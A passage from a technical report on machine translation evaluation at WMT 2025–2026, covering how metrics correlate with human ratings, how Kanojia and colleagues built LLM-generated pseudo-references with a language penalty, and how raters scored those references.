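| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 with the reference | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25 without it | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| TASER with the reference | 0.846 | 0.840 |
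| TASER without it | 0.833 | 0.836 |

COMET's deficit to chrF shrinks from 0.080 to 0.016. chrF's own score hardly changes, presumably because few teams still optimise for it. The tuned systems therefore explain much of chrF's system-level lead over COMET, but not all of it.

The table also shows that the benefit of a reference to MetricX-25 in 2025 falls from 0.046 to 0.002 when systems optimised for the metric are excluded. This suggests that a reference adds almost nothing to a strong metric when the systems being compared haven't been optimised for that metric. A reference helps mostly by making the metric harder to exploit, because developers of competing systems can't optimise for a translator's independent text. The segment-level results might differ, since MetricX-25 gained 0.015 from the reference at that level with all systems included.

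Kanojia and colleagues, citing the findings of the 2025 translation contest, write that human evaluators have repeatedly rated references below the top systems.

### References without translators in 2026

WMT relaxed its rule against post-editing for the 2026 translation task and encouraged translators to start from machine output (WMT, 2026). It said that many language pairs would have no human reference. It also dropped the preliminary ranking by metrics and promised that people would rate all the systems except obviously broken ones. In earlier years, metrics had helped decide which systems the raters saw, which gave tuned systems a second advantage.

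In its call for metrics that predict quality scores, WMT (2026) told participants that any reference would be either a post-edited machine translation or a pseudo-reference. But the test files also have a label for references by human translators, and the raters did score some translations that people had written from scratch. Metric developers can use the labels to give pseudo-references less weight. The related task of marking errors, for which WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs, uses the same files.

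The organisers presented their findings in Budapest at the end of October 2026. The paper on metrics is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Small models that anyone can download evidently did well as judges that year.

Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for 16 language pairs. Ten of these had no human reference of any kind. They worked in four steps:

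1. Seven language models translated the 3,277 documents. Most of them did so several times with different prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document.
2. The reference-free versions of MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET scored all 80,000 or so candidates.
3. A program chose one candidate for each document on the basis of these scores.
4. GPT-5.5 corrected the chosen text where its score was especially poor.

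The third step is the difficult one, because the obviously broken candidates are already gone and metrics are weakest at choosing between fairly good translations. Kanojia and colleagues checked the three metrics against the human ratings from 2025. When comparing two translations of the same passage, each metric agreed with the human preference only 56–58% of the time. MetricX was the best of the three at ranking whole systems, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 against 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. A weighted combination of all three did no better than MetricX alone, so the final program relied on MetricX and used xCOMET only to break near-ties.

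### The wrong-language picks

The 154 picks flagged as in the wrong language came from an earlier version of the program, which combined the rankings by MetricX and CometKiwi. Most were in three of the 16 language pairs. For Belarusian, with 198 documents, the program chose 50 texts in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. For Kazakh, also with 198 documents, it chose 54 in the wrong language, 51 of them in Russian. For Armenian it chose 14 in the wrong language, 13 of them in Russian.

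Models have far more text to learn from in Russian than in neighbouring Kazakh or Armenian, though Russian is not closely related to Kazakh and does not share an alphabet with Armenian. A weaker model asked for Kazakh sometimes writes good Russian instead, and the metrics scored this higher than mediocre Kazakh.

One document is a transcript of an old film, with lines like "Lois, phone." Despite an explicit instruction to translate it into Kazakh, the model EuroLLM wrote fluent Russian, and all three metrics scored its output above every other candidate. MetricX, on which lower is better, gave it 1.65, while the best-scoring candidate in Kazakh got 2.58.

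Two obvious fixes worked only partly. Choosing the candidate most similar to the other leading candidates cut the wrong-language picks from 154 to 87. Some remained because several models sometimes made the same mistake, which made their outputs similar. Having GPT-5.5 post-edit every document left only 19, and 18 of those were false alarms in which the language identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay. But GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents to correct a fault in fewer than 5%.

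Kanojia and colleagues therefore built the language check into the choice itself. Each candidate gets the score

$$F = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} - 3p$$

where *x* is its MetricX score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the candidates for that document. The identifier's confidence that the text is in the wrong language is *p*, which is zero if the language is right. For the film transcript, the Russian candidate starts at 0.82 and the Kazakh one at 0.71. The identifier is certain about the Russian, so it loses 3 points and ends at −2.18, and the Kazakh translation wins.

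Without the penalty, the final program would have chosen 162 documents in the wrong language. A penalty of 1 would have reduced that to 12, and the penalty of 3 that was used reduced it to none. The penalty worsened the average MetricX score of the pseudo-references by only about 0.05, which shows that the metric was barely sensitive to the language of the text. However, the penalty relies on the language identifier, so it also lowers the ranking of some correct Indonesian translations that the identifier misclassifies as Malay.

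### What the raters thought of the pseudo-references

Kanojia and colleagues entered their pseudo-references in the contest as an ordinary system, so WMT's raters scored them. The pseudo-references averaged 75.8 out of 100 on the ESA scale and came 13th of 44. Averaging within each document first lowers their score to 67.4 and their rank to 20th. The score drops because the pseudo-references did worst on transcripts of spoken videos. Raters saw each transcript as a single item, so transcripts make up a fifth of the rated segments but two thirds of the documents.

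Human translations from scratch came first on either calculation. Post-edited translations came eighth by segment and second by document. The raters scored different systems on different passages, so the ranks are only a rough guide. A direct comparison on the same passages is safer:

| Passages | Pseudo-reference | Human, from scratch | Pseudo-reference | Human, post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
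| All | 78.0 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 80.5 |
| Without spoken documents | 80.2 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 79.7 |
| Spoken documents only | 69.2 | 83.4 | 63.9 | 83.4 |

The pseudo-reference has two columns because the two sets of passages differ. It was 14 to 20 points behind the human translators on the spoken documents and two to four points behind on the rest.

The human translators did as well on speech as on other texts. The models worked from error-containing machine transcripts of the videos and at most a written description, but the raters judged the translations against the video itself. A translator who had watched it would have had a clear advantage. This may be why human translation came first again in 2026 after losing its lead in 2024. The later contests used harder and more varied material, and a human reference may still be the best available for material that a model can't fully see or hear.

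The larger problem was the choice of candidates. On the 4,912 segments where the program kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pseudo-references scored 81.4, close to the six strongest systems in the contest. On the 2,541 segments where it kept one by an open-weight model, most often a specialised translation model, they scored 65.2. The two sets were about equally hard to translate, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored about the same on both (82.8 and 82.5). Kanojia and colleagues estimate that using only GPT-5.5 and Gemini translations would have raised the average from 75.9 to about 81.

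The program chose badly because it relied on MetricX. Over all the candidates, MetricX gave its best average score to TranslateGemma, a translation model from Google, ahead of both GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The raters gave the documents that TranslateGemma supplied an average of 54.1, against 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini. Across the seven model families, MetricX scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.07). Kanojia and colleagues had warned that the models writing the candidates might have been tuned on the same type of metric later used to choose between them. Their results don't prove that this happened, but they look much like the 2025 results for systems that had optimised for metrics, except that here the inflated scores determined what went into the references.

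For Armenian and Kazakh, the language penalty had the lucky side effect of ruling out so many open-weight candidates that the two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, supplied nearly all the references. These were two of the language pairs on which the pseudo-references came closest to the best systems. For Belarusian, the pseudo-references were nine points behind the best systems, although GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrote most of them too.

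### Ranking systems with pseudo-references

A reference five points worse than a human one could still be good enough for ranking systems. To test this, Kanojia and colleagues scored the contest's systems with chrF and compared the ranking with the raters'. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch, they ranked 30 systems against both references. Kendall's tau with the raters' ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human ones, so with either reference the order of roughly nine in ten pairs of systems matched the raters'.

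This fits the calculation for the Cotto example, in which faults that affect all systems alike narrow the gaps without changing the order. The test was limited, however, because it used only chrF and covered only language pairs with human references, which excluded the three pairs with the most wrong-language picks. Over all 16 language pairs, the tau for the pseudo-references was 0.63, but without human references for every pair, nobody can tell how much of the drop the pseudo-references caused.

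One system, GPT-5.5, did benefit from the pseudo-references, 23% of which it had written. It had the highest chrF score against them, 64.0, although the raters placed it eighth. A tau of 0.83 is compatible with this kind of error, because one misplaced system barely affects a ranking of 30.
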